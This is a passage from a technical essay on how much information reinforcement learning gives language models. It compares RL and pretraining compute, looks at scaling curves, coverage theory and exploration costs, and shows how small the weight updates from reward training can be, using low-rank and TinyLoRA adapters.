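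A footnote in the same article cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would have grown from 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024 to match it by May 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close, as he had said in October in his original post, *how well does rl scale*. He gives no calculation for this judgement, which is the basis for the table's GPT-5 entry.

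Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (9 February 2026) was the first clear statement by a developer that post-training had used more compute than the base model's pretraining. It says that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than before on the same pretrained model, but it gives no compute figures or units and doesn't name the base model. If nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning for the earlier Composer 1 would have used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining. Post-training compute can also exceed pretraining compute more easily when a company starts from a modest base model than when it has just done the largest pretraining run it could afford.

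The ratio appears to be even larger for Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, open models from the Chinese company Moonshot. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* interprets a chart from Cursor as showing that 85% of the model's compute went to Cursor's own additional training and 7.5% to each Kimi model. Cursor would then have used nearly six times as much compute as the two Kimi models combined. But Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes continued pretraining on next-token prediction as well as reinforcement learning, so the 85% can't all be reinforcement learning.

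Outside researchers have no reliable figures for how the closed flagship models of 2026 split training compute between stages. To calculate the split, they would need the FLOP or GPU-hours of each stage. To convert those into information, they would also need the number of episodes, their lengths and their pass rates. Denain and Wu say the main obstacle to extending their analysis is the lack of reliable spending data, and they hope that OpenAI and Anthropic will reveal more when they go public. Reinforcement learning plausibly now takes half or more of the compute in the final training run at some of these companies, but nobody outside can confirm it.

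### From compute to bits

An equal share of compute would still be far from an equal share of information. As an order-of-magnitude illustration, take a model pretrained on 10¹³ tokens at Ord's estimate of 3 bits each, and suppose that it then generates another 10¹³ tokens in reinforcement learning, with at most one bit per episode:

| Training | Episodes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 10¹³ tokens | – | 3 × 10¹³ |
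| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 tokens per episode | 10⁹ | at most 10⁹ |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000,000 tokens per episode | 10⁷ | at most 10⁷ |

A given number of tokens takes roughly as much compute in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. By the usual rule of thumb, training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per weight and generating it takes another 2, so a reinforcement-learning token takes about a third more compute than a pretraining token. That difference is negligible compared with the gaps in the table, which are a factor of 30,000 in the second row and 3 million in the third. The gaps would be narrower at the lower estimate of 0.2 bits per pretraining token, and wider on tasks with low pass rates.

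R1-Zero's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 4.4 × 10¹³ bits at the same rate, while its 5.3 million reinforcement learning episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Reinforcement learning took about one twenty-seventh as many GPU-hours as pretraining but provided less than one eight-millionth as much information. Even so, the absolute amounts in the table are not small. A billion bits is 125 megabytes and ten million bits is 1.25 megabytes, while the program for a useful algorithm may take up only a few kilobytes.

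These ceilings assume that each episode ends in a single success-or-failure score. Composer 2.5 shows why the share of compute alone may not be enough to estimate how much information a model received in training. Its episodes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Cursor found that the final reward was a noisy guide to which decisions had gone wrong. Cursor therefore also trains the model using hints. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a list of the available tools into the transcript at that point. It then trains the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it gives with the hint. This provides a signal on every token of the message being corrected, and the information comes from whoever or whatever wrote the hint. Cursor applied the method to behaviours such as coding style and communication, during the same run as the ordinary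 rewards.

### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord's scaling claim rests on two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition against reinforcement-learning compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, the compute used to answer each question. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic. Increasing inference compute by a factor of about 100 raises the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raises it from about 33% to 66%.

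A tenfold increase in inference compute therefore adds about 30 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in training compute adds 16.5. At the training rate, a 60-point rise would take 60/16.5, or 3.6, factors of ten. A later OpenAI graph that covers both o1 and o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four factors of ten, or 3.9 factors for 60 points. Ord rounds both figures to four and concludes that reinforcement-learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

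Ord also compares successive models. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. The second comparison is weaker evidence for the rule, because Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's reinforcement-learning compute and says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase.

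To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord adds two outside estimates, one from a study of board games, that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Doubling the number of factors of ten again, from three to six, gives a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning for an improvement like that from one GPT generation to the next. Developers could afford the first increases because they started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase takes the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times the cost. Ord expects perhaps one or two more steps before the approach becomes too expensive.

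In an earlier essay he asks what the extra training actually bought. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model he assumes it started from, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He first estimates how well the reasoning model would score with only as many tokens as the older one used, and then how much its longer answers add:

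| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

Longer answers thus account for between 63% and 92% of the improvement. Ord also credits reinforcement learning with enabling the model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens, so its contribution isn't limited to the rest of the improvement. If the base model couldn't use the extra length at all, training may have taught it a new procedure for doing so, such as checking a result and starting again. Or the base model may have already done this occasionally, and training made it common. The split between training and inference gains is consistent with both explanations.

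### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs productive, but questions how reliable the 10,000-fold figure is. The o1 graphs contain few points, the original version has no numbers on the compute axis, and slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Ord's paper reproduces a later version with relative numbers on that axis, which solves only the second problem.

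Better methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI points out that the improved method in Khatri and colleagues' experiments had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, doubling the slope halves the number of factors of ten needed for the same gain, so a 10,000-fold requirement drops to 100-fold. Those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't give a corrected figure for OpenAI's models. They do show that the 10,000-fold figure is specific to particular training runs and could be quite different for later ones. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was still a tiny part of training costs.

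Part of the reply is that expensive reasoning may become cheaper. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

The article also claims that scaling up reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, and it mentions many of METR's tasks as examples. This claim matters more for the question of new algorithms because, if it is right, training adds something that repeated or longer attempts can't replace. But the article gives no sampling data comparing a base model with the model trained from it, so the claim remains an informed judgement.

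### Why a constant penalty cannot explain the slope

The small amount of information in each reward does not by itself account for the poor returns that Ord links to it. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of pretraining compute:

P = a + b · log C

If reinforcement learning obtains only 1/k as much from each unit of compute, then C/k replaces C:

P = a + b · log(C/k) = (a − b · log k) + b · log C

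The curve moves down by a fixed amount, or equivalently to the right, but its slope is still b. With k = 10,000, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to reach any given level, but each further tenfold increase would produce the same gain as in pretraining. The curve flattens only if the information per unit of compute keeps falling as training proceeds.

Ord has accepted this objection and says he meant to draw only a qualitative connection between two large inefficiencies. He answers that growing episodes can explain part of the slope. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, total compute grows as n², so performance that rises with log n rises only half as fast with the log of compute. More generally, if length grows as nᵐ, the slope falls by a factor of m + 1.

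By Ord's estimates, reinforcement learning needs six factors of ten in compute where pretraining needs two, or three times as many. Proportional growth in episode length explains a factor of two of that threefold difference, leaving a factor of 1.5 unexplained. Some of the rest might come from overfitting, because the model trains repeatedly on a limited set of tasks. Developers could reduce overfitting by building more tasks, which becomes relatively cheaper as spending on compute rises. They could also limit how long episodes grow. Ord's slope may therefore describe an early period in which compute was cheap to scale and good tasks were scarce.

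### Published scaling curves

Khatri and colleagues provide much better data than the o1 graphs, though for smaller models. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights, and combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL. Every 100 steps they measured the average pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held out from a training set of 53,000. To these results they fitted an S-shaped curve:

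R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, training achieves 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Near the middle, the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which is how Ord interprets the o1 graphs too.

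The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the later results closely followed the prediction. This regularity lets developers compare methods using little compute before committing to a large run. On shorter runs, the ceiling for ScaleRL was about 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02 across three repeats.

The ceiling depends on the particular combination of model, method and tasks. The experiments count against reading it as the limit of what the base model knew, or of what rewards could teach it. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with no change to the base model or the rewards. Changing the loss function also raised it. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, even though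 longer episodes provide fewer bits per token. The base model also matters, since a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller model used.

ScaleRL also shows how extra compute can produce gains without supplying many more bits about the right answers. It scaled up training mainly by repeating the same set of about 52,000 problems. If it takes 20 bits to single out the correct answer to each problem, enough to choose one from a million, the whole set contains roughly a million bits. Further attempts can't reveal more than that about which answers the checker accepts. Most of the later training must have been finding and strengthening better ways to reach answers that the rewards had already identified or would soon identify.

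Developers of larger models report similarly smooth progress. When Meta announced the model Muse Spark in April 2026, it showed pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Microsoft AI (2026) describes log-linear improvement over many thousands of steps for its model MAI-Thinking-1. If episodes get longer during training, each step uses more compute, so the same progress has a shallower slope when plotted against compute instead of steps.

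How far such lines can be extended is uncertain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of training on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

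Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves mathematically, from a simplified model of training in which reinforcement learning adds no new strategies. The learner chooses a strategy from a fixed set and then writes an answer, and rewards shift probability towards the strategies that work. Over a limited range of compute, the resulting rise in score is close to both a straight line and an S-curve. The proof makes strong assumptions, including a single training prompt and an answering stage that has already stopped improving, so it doesn't show that real models work this way. But it does show that reweighting alone can produce a long, smooth rise in scores, so such a rise is no evidence of new procedures. It isn't evidence against them either, because an average pass rate doesn't distinguish a strategy that became more common from one that appeared for the first time.

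### Gains from other stages of training

The improvement from one frontier model to the next is even harder to attribute to rewards, because developers also change the base model, add mid-training and distil stronger models by training on their text. Ord notes that his own analysis, which compares publicly released models, includes all gains from other sources and so exaggerates the effect of reinforcement learning.

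These stages also interact. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes continued pretraining on code-heavy data, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor found that lower loss in the first stage led to better performance after the second. Someone who saw only the final score could credit reinforcement learning with knowledge that came from next-token training. Continued pretraining may also have raised the pass rate on some tasks from nearly zero to a level where reinforcement learning could begin to work, in which case neither stage would have been enough by itself.

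Distillation causes a different problem, because one model can learn a procedure through reinforcement learning and another can then learn it from the first through next-token training. DeepSeek-V3 acquired reasoning abilities this way with very little post-training compute of its own. Microsoft AI took the opposite approach with MAI-Thinking-1, on the principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them by imitation. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute a larger model used to write its synthetic data. If so, the boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning blurs, since some of the next model's pretraining text may come from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

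Composer 1.5 allows a cleaner comparison with its predecessor than most commercial releases do, because Cursor kept the same pretrained model and increased reinforcement learning 20-fold. Scores on Cursor's internal coding benchmark continued to rise, most of all on difficult tasks. But Cursor also trained the new model to think before acting and to summarise its own work when it ran out of context, so the two versions approached tasks differently. Cursor published scores for the finished model but no test of how often the base model would have solved the same tasks in several hundred attempts.

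## How much information a new algorithm needs and how training can find it

A large reinforcement-learning run provides something like ten million to a billion bits. Whether that is enough to learn a new algorithm depends on two requirements that people often conflate. The run must provide enough bits to specify the algorithm, given what the model has already learned. The model must also discover the algorithm, because training can't reward a procedure until the model has carried it out at least once. Large runs usually provide enough bits, but the model may still fail to discover a procedure that takes only a few bytes to write down.

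### Description length

The standard measure of how much information something contains is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the program may also consult something else, such as a trained model, the result is a conditional description length. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, apply this idea to language models. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define:

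C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The same quantity without access to θ is usually much larger, and the difference is the information the model already contains about the task.

To find a greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm, a program written from scratch would also have to understand the question and do arithmetic. A model that can already read the question and divide with remainder only needs to learn the loop, which can be described in one sentence of under 100 characters. At 8 bits per character, that is less than 800 bits. If the model can't divide, the description must also explain division, but it would still be short.

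No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built working programs and measured their lengths, which gives upper limits. Some of their programs contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them. Others contained the weights of an adapter or a compressed prompt. They tested three open models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights, on school mathematics, translation and following instructions. Programs of at most 151 kilobytes, and often only a few kilobytes, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

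A program of 4 kilobytes contains 32,768 bits. Ten million bits is about 300 times that much, and a billion bits is about 30,000 times. Even at a pass rate of 1%, where each scored episode carries 0.081 bits, about 400,000 episodes could in principle supply enough bits for the program. That is less than a tenth of the episodes DeepSeek-R1-Zero used. Real training extracts less than the maximum, but these figures leave a wide margin for that.

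The margin isn't guaranteed for every task. For models that had only been pretrained, Vergara-Browne and colleagues typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. If a task required a gigabyte, a billion reward bits (125 megabytes) would not be enough. However, there may be shorter programs that the researchers didn't find. Post-training shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude, but it can include supervised fine-tuning, so the reduction doesn't show how much information came from rewards.

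Program length is also only a rough guide to how training must change a network's weights, because a network doesn't run Python. Some procedures that take one line of code, such as repeating an exact operation a million times, are hard for a language model to carry out. Recognising sarcasm may take one sentence of instruction to a language model but an enormous program without one. In theory, changing the machine that runs the programs changes every description length by at most a constant, but for an algorithm of a few kilobytes, the constant may be larger than the algorithm. Gradient descent also doesn't look for the shortest encoding, and may spread a simple procedure over millions of weights.

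The number of weights that change is no better a guide. Given the base model, the training code, the prompts and the random seed, the sequence of rewards determines every final weight, provided the hardware gives identical results each time. A billion altered weights may therefore take only a few million bits to describe. If short programs generate the problems and check the answers, the description can be shorter still, because anyone could recreate the rewards by rerunning the training. A few kilobytes could then describe the result of months of computation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on running time in their definition, and they count the length of the finished program but not the effort of finding it.

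### A 20-bit secret

Suppose the correct answer to a task is a secret string of 20 random bits, and the model starts with no idea what it is. The secret is shorter than three characters of text, but there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. If the checker gives 1 for the complete string and 0 for anything else, a guess carries on average:

H(2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.00002 bits

At that rate, it takes about a million guesses to collect 20 bits. Crossing off each wrong guess would reduce that to about half a million on average. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, and with eight attempts per group, only about one group in 131,000 would contain a success.

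Now suppose the model submits one bit at a time and the checker marks each one. Each mark gives the model a full bit of information whether the guess is right or wrong, as in the earlier coin-toss example, so twenty guesses reveal the secret.

Adding one bit to the secret doubles the number of guesses needed when the reward is all-or-nothing, but adds only one guess when each bit is rewarded separately. With an all-or-nothing reward, finding a 100-bit secret, which is about as long as a 13-character word, would take around 10³⁰ guesses. A training run that could get a billion bits of information from moderately difficult tasks would get practically none from trying to guess this secret.

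Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, each problem has a single correct answer of N tokens, and each token has k options. If the reward scores only complete answers, the number of scored attempts can grow as kᴺ in the worst case. If a checker can confirm after each token that the answer is correct so far, the number grows as N × k. For a 20-bit secret (N = 20, k = 2), kᴺ is 1,048,576 and N × k is 40.

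Their theorems also show that, with outcome rewards, the number of attempts training needs grows exponentially with the length of the answer, because the model must find a correct answer before it can learn from it. Given enough attempts at each problem, the number of different problems needed does not grow exponentially with length. If the base model already gives the correct answer with some reasonable probability α, the number of attempts grows with 1/α instead, so the model can learn an answer it finds once in a thousand attempts, however long that answer is.

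These results apply to a simplified model in which training adjusts only the final linear layer. Real problems tend to have many correct solutions, so a model is more likely to find one by chance. But Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, in the worst case, no method that relies on outcome rewards can avoid the exponential scaling, whether or not it uses policy gradients.

### Intermediate steps

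A model can still learn the secret from a checker that only marks complete answers if the tasks get harder gradually. The developer might begin by rewarding the model for the first five bits, which it guesses correctly once in 32 attempts. When the model gives those reliably, the developer requires the first ten bits. The model already gets five of them right, so its pass rate is again 1 in 32 instead of 1 in 1,024, and it can learn all 20 bits in four such stages.

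| Bits added per stage | Stages | Pass rate at the start of each stage | Expected attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 in 32 | 128 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 4 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 in 2 | 40 |

The table assumes that one success makes a stage reliable and that the model learns nothing from failures, which is why the last row shows 40 rather than 20. Actual training needs many successes. But even if each five-bit stage took a thousand times as many attempts, the total would be 128,000, about an eighth of the all-or-nothing figure.

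The same arithmetic applies to the earlier ten-move procedure, where the chance of getting each move right is one in ten and the chance of completing a run is one in ten billion. If training starts with one-move problems and adds one move at a time, each stage needs about ten attempts for a first success, or about a hundred in total.

The designer of a curriculum supplies its additional information. To write a checker for the first five bits of a secret, for example, the designer must know those bits. In mathematics and programming, intermediate checkers often take little extra work, because the same program can check easy and hard problems. A program that checks the greatest common divisor of 12 and 8 also works for two ten-digit numbers. A large training set with problems of mixed difficulty may contain a suitable sequence that nobody planned.

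A model that has learned to do three rounds of Euclid's division may manage a fourth without any reward for it, whereas knowing nineteen bits of a random secret doesn't help it guess the twentieth. But algorithms also present an obstacle that random secrets don't, because easy problems can reward the wrong procedure. With small numbers, listing factors works as well as Euclid's method, so the early stages of training may strengthen a habit that fails in later ones. Experiments with staged training address how often language models get past such obstacles.

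### The support argument

Some researchers argue that training on outcome rewards can't take a model beyond what its base model could already produce. A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any prompt, the correct answers in the trained model's support were already in the base model's. The proof relies on the fact that the model learns only from its own samples. If the base model gives a solution a probability of exactly zero, the model never samples it, so no reward can strengthen it. The trained model's pass@k therefore can't exceed the base model's as k, the number of attempts, grows without limit.

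The theorem rules out almost nothing in practice, as its authors recognise. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. An exponential is always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability and every possible answer is in the support, unless the developers exclude unlikely tokens during sampling. Wu and colleagues therefore propose an "empirical support" that includes only the correct answers whose probability is above a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁴. Answers below the threshold are unlikely to appear in a realistic number of attempts.

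The threshold makes sense for a final answer or a procedure, but not for an exact transcript, since almost any exact wording is improbable. Wu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by counting solved problems in their experiments.

They also try to show that training gives little probability to answers below the threshold if it keeps the model close to the base model. They express closeness as a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Their upper limit on the probability of such an answer after an update contains the term √(2δ), where δ is the permitted divergence. This limit is too loose to rule out a new procedure, because with δ = 0.01 the term alone is 0.14, which would allow an answer that the base model almost never gives to reach a probability of 14%.

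A penalty on KL divergence makes unusual behaviour costly without forbidding it. Making a one-in-a-million answer certain requires a divergence of log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, and some training methods leave out the penalty altogether. Wu and colleagues also work out what ideal reward training would do if it could adjust the probability of every answer directly. If correct answers start with a total probability c, and training multiplies the weight of each one by a factor w, their new probability is:

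c′ = wc / (1 − c + wc)

With c = 10⁻⁶ and w = 10⁶, the result is about one half. They acknowledge that such reweighting can make rare solutions practical to find. But in a real training run, the only way to find out which answers to reweight is to sample them.

The support argument also considers one prompt at a time, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on three-step problems can therefore make a correct four-step solution more likely before the model has ever produced one. The relevant support is that of the current model, which changes throughout training. A solution may have a probability of one in a billion under the base model, one in a thousand after training on some easier problems, and one in ten after training on some more. The model never needs to sample a solution that is too unlikely to appear in practice at that stage of training.

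If the current model never produces a solution to a problem in the attempts it is allowed, and training on other problems doesn't help, then outcome rewards can't teach it that solution.

### The cost of exploration

Theoretical work on coverage describes how this cost depends on the base model. In this literature, coverage refers to how much probability the model gives to good responses, not to the set of problems it solves. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a coverage coefficient:

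C_cov = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y

Here π_ref is the base model and π* is the best policy that training could reach, given a penalty for moving away from the base model. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one would have to draw from the base model to get a good one. For the 20-bit secret, it is about a million if π* always gives the right string.

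They prove that coverage limits how quickly any algorithm in their framework can run. In the proof, a single hidden response earns a high reward. An algorithm can find it by sampling from the base model about C_cov times, or by trying many parameter settings until one makes the response likely, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It can avoid both only by scoring a substantial fraction of all possible responses.

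But the number of rewards doesn't have to grow with the coverage coefficient. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm generates many responses, but in its first phase it obtains rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones already scored. With a weaker base model, it needs more responses but not more scores, so the shortage in this setting is of good attempts rather than information from rewards. This works because they assume that rewards depend linearly on a limited set of features. The scores of some responses therefore help to predict others, whereas a random secret has no such pattern to use.

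Exploring token by token can further reduce the computation needed. If each correct token is half as likely under the base model as under the best policy, the ratio between the two probabilities is 2 for each token but 2²⁰ for a 20-token response. Foster and colleagues show that the computation can depend on the token-level ratio if the algorithm explores from partial responses and the problem meets some other conditions. This resembles the advantage of checking an answer after every token.

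Coverage usually comes from pretraining. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the share of responses in a reference distribution that are at least N times less likely under the trained model. They prove that a small share is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where the model makes N attempts and a checker keeps the best. They say that some form of coverage is also thought to be necessary for GRPO and similar methods, but that the theory for these is less developed.

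They also find that next-token training can provide good coverage even when one would expect poor coverage from its loss. For some models, the total error over a response grows with its length, but coverage does not get worse. In an experiment with a graph-reasoning task, however, coverage sometimes got worse as the model's distribution came closer to the data's. Cursor's finding that a lower loss before reinforcement learning led to better results afterwards may therefore not always hold. The theory also assumes that good responses are reasonably common in the data, and Chen and colleagues see little hope of coverage for a task that the data do not cover.

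Coverage can be good on average but poor on some problems. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu look at the probability of a correct answer on the prompts where the base model does worst. On the benchmark MATH-500, they estimate that Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-8B does better than its base model over much of the range, but that both have a probability of zero on the hardest problems. These estimates come from a limited number of samples, so zero means only that none of the sampled answers to those problems were correct.

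All three groups prove important results for models whose internal features are fixed. Such models can't represent a network that develops a new feature during training, although Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning large networks resembles the fixed-feature case. Lower bounds of this kind also describe the hardest problems in a class, so they show that some algorithms would be impractical to discover through outcome rewards, but not that most useful ones would be.

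### Reinforcement learning from scratch

Older systems show that reinforcement learning can produce procedures absent at the start of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which began with random weights and knew only the rules. In chess, it played 44 million games against itself and became stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. A win, draw or loss carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so the results of these games contain at most about 70 million bits, which is within the range for a large language-model run.

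But AlphaZero learned from much more than the results. Before each move it ran a search of 800 simulated continuations, and the network learned to predict how often the search had chosen each possible move, which gave it a detailed target for every position. Over 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, it received nearly 3 billion targets, though some positions may have appeared more than once. The targets came from the rules, the results and a great deal of computation, with no human examples of good play.

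AlphaZero also shows that an algorithm with a short description can take a lot of training to find. The rules of chess and the training program are short, and together they specify how to produce a superhuman player, but running the program still took millions of games.

AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can find a procedure that was absent from the starting network, but not that policy gradients with one reward per episode can do the same. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses from many thousands of tokens. Chess also has an exact simulator, and self-play automatically supplies opponents of suitable strength. DeepSeek tried a similar tree search while developing R1 and found it hard to scale, partly because text has many more possible continuations than chess.

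A closer precedent is RL², which Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) introduced in *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, using a policy gradient method without any search. In one set of tasks, the network chose among slot-machine levers with unknown chances of paying out. It saw its earlier choices and their rewards, and had to balance trying new levers against using the best one found so far. Because the chances changed with each new task, the network had to learn a procedure for finding a good lever rather than memorise which one was good.

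After training on at most a few hundred million pulls, the network did nearly as well as algorithms that mathematicians had designed for the problem. It adapted to new sets of levers through its memory, with no further change to its weights. On the hardest version, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, it did worse than the Gittins index, a well-known mathematical solution. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method, so it was capable of a better procedure than the one it had learned from reward.

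Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) reported similar results in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. In one task, one of eleven levers gave a small reward but revealed which of the others was best. The network learned to pull it first and then use that information, although another lever would probably have given a larger immediate reward. Through rewards, it had learned a procedure for gathering information within an episode.

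These experiments had advantages that language-model training often lacks. The networks received a reward after every pull instead of one at the end, and random choices earned rewards often enough for learning to begin. A language model in a long task may try thousands of actions without success. But it starts out far more capable than those networks, since it can already adapt to examples in its prompt. It may therefore need much less information from rewards to acquire a useful learning procedure, though its existing ability also makes it harder to tell whether the procedure is new.

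## How small a change reinforcement learning makes to the model

If reward training mostly brings out abilities that a language model already has, a small change to the model should be enough to produce the improvement. Researchers have measured this change by looking for the smallest update to the weights that still works and the fewest output tokens that must differ, and both are often surprisingly small. In one experiment, an update of 26 bytes produced about two-thirds of the improvement that came from training all 7.6 billion weights. But a few bytes can have a large effect on a network that already contains most of what a task needs, so the size of an update is only indirect evidence of what the model learned.

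### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling constant, and the adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, B is one column of 4,096 numbers and A is one row of 4,096, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A rank-1 adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the matrix's output, in proportion to how far the input points in one direction.

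Thinking Machines used a policy gradient method to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They chose Llama because Alibaba's Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. With the best learning rate for each method, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within experimental noise. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix of this model together have about 3 million weights, or 0.04% of the model's total.

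This result is consistent with the earlier count of at most 320,000 bits for the MATH run, because the rank-1 adapter's 3 million weights could store about 6 million bits at 2 bits each. That would be enough even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million reward bits, and a rank-1 adapter for R1-Zero would have far more weights because its base model is much larger than Llama-3.1-8B. Thinking Machines predict that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but they don't report testing this.

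Small adapters can run out of capacity in supervised training. On two datasets of written answers, low-rank adapters matched full training at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. An adapter's position also matters. In supervised training, adapters with 250 million weights on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, did worse than adapters with 240 million on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reward training on MATH. The number of trained weights is therefore an imperfect measure of what an update can do.

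A further experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set of problems. The model improved almost identically with adapters of different ranks and with full training, including on AIME problems that were not in the training set. With both methods, its responses grew longer, and it backtracked and checked its own work. The smaller *Tina* reasoning models, which have 1.5 billion weights, also used adapters for reward training and were competitive with other reward-trained models built on the same base.

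### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a method called TinyLoRA to go far below the size of a rank-1 adapter. It starts with singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix connects them. TinyLoRA keeps the r strongest pairs (two in the main experiments) and changes only how they mix:

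W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, and each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, each of which shifts many weights at once in a fixed pattern. Even with one number per matrix, a model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices in each layer would need 560 numbers, so TinyLoRA lets many matrices share the same numbers. In the extreme case, a single number controls the whole update.

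GRPO training brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K with 13 such numbers, stored in 16 bits each, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% and 84% with updates of the same sizes.

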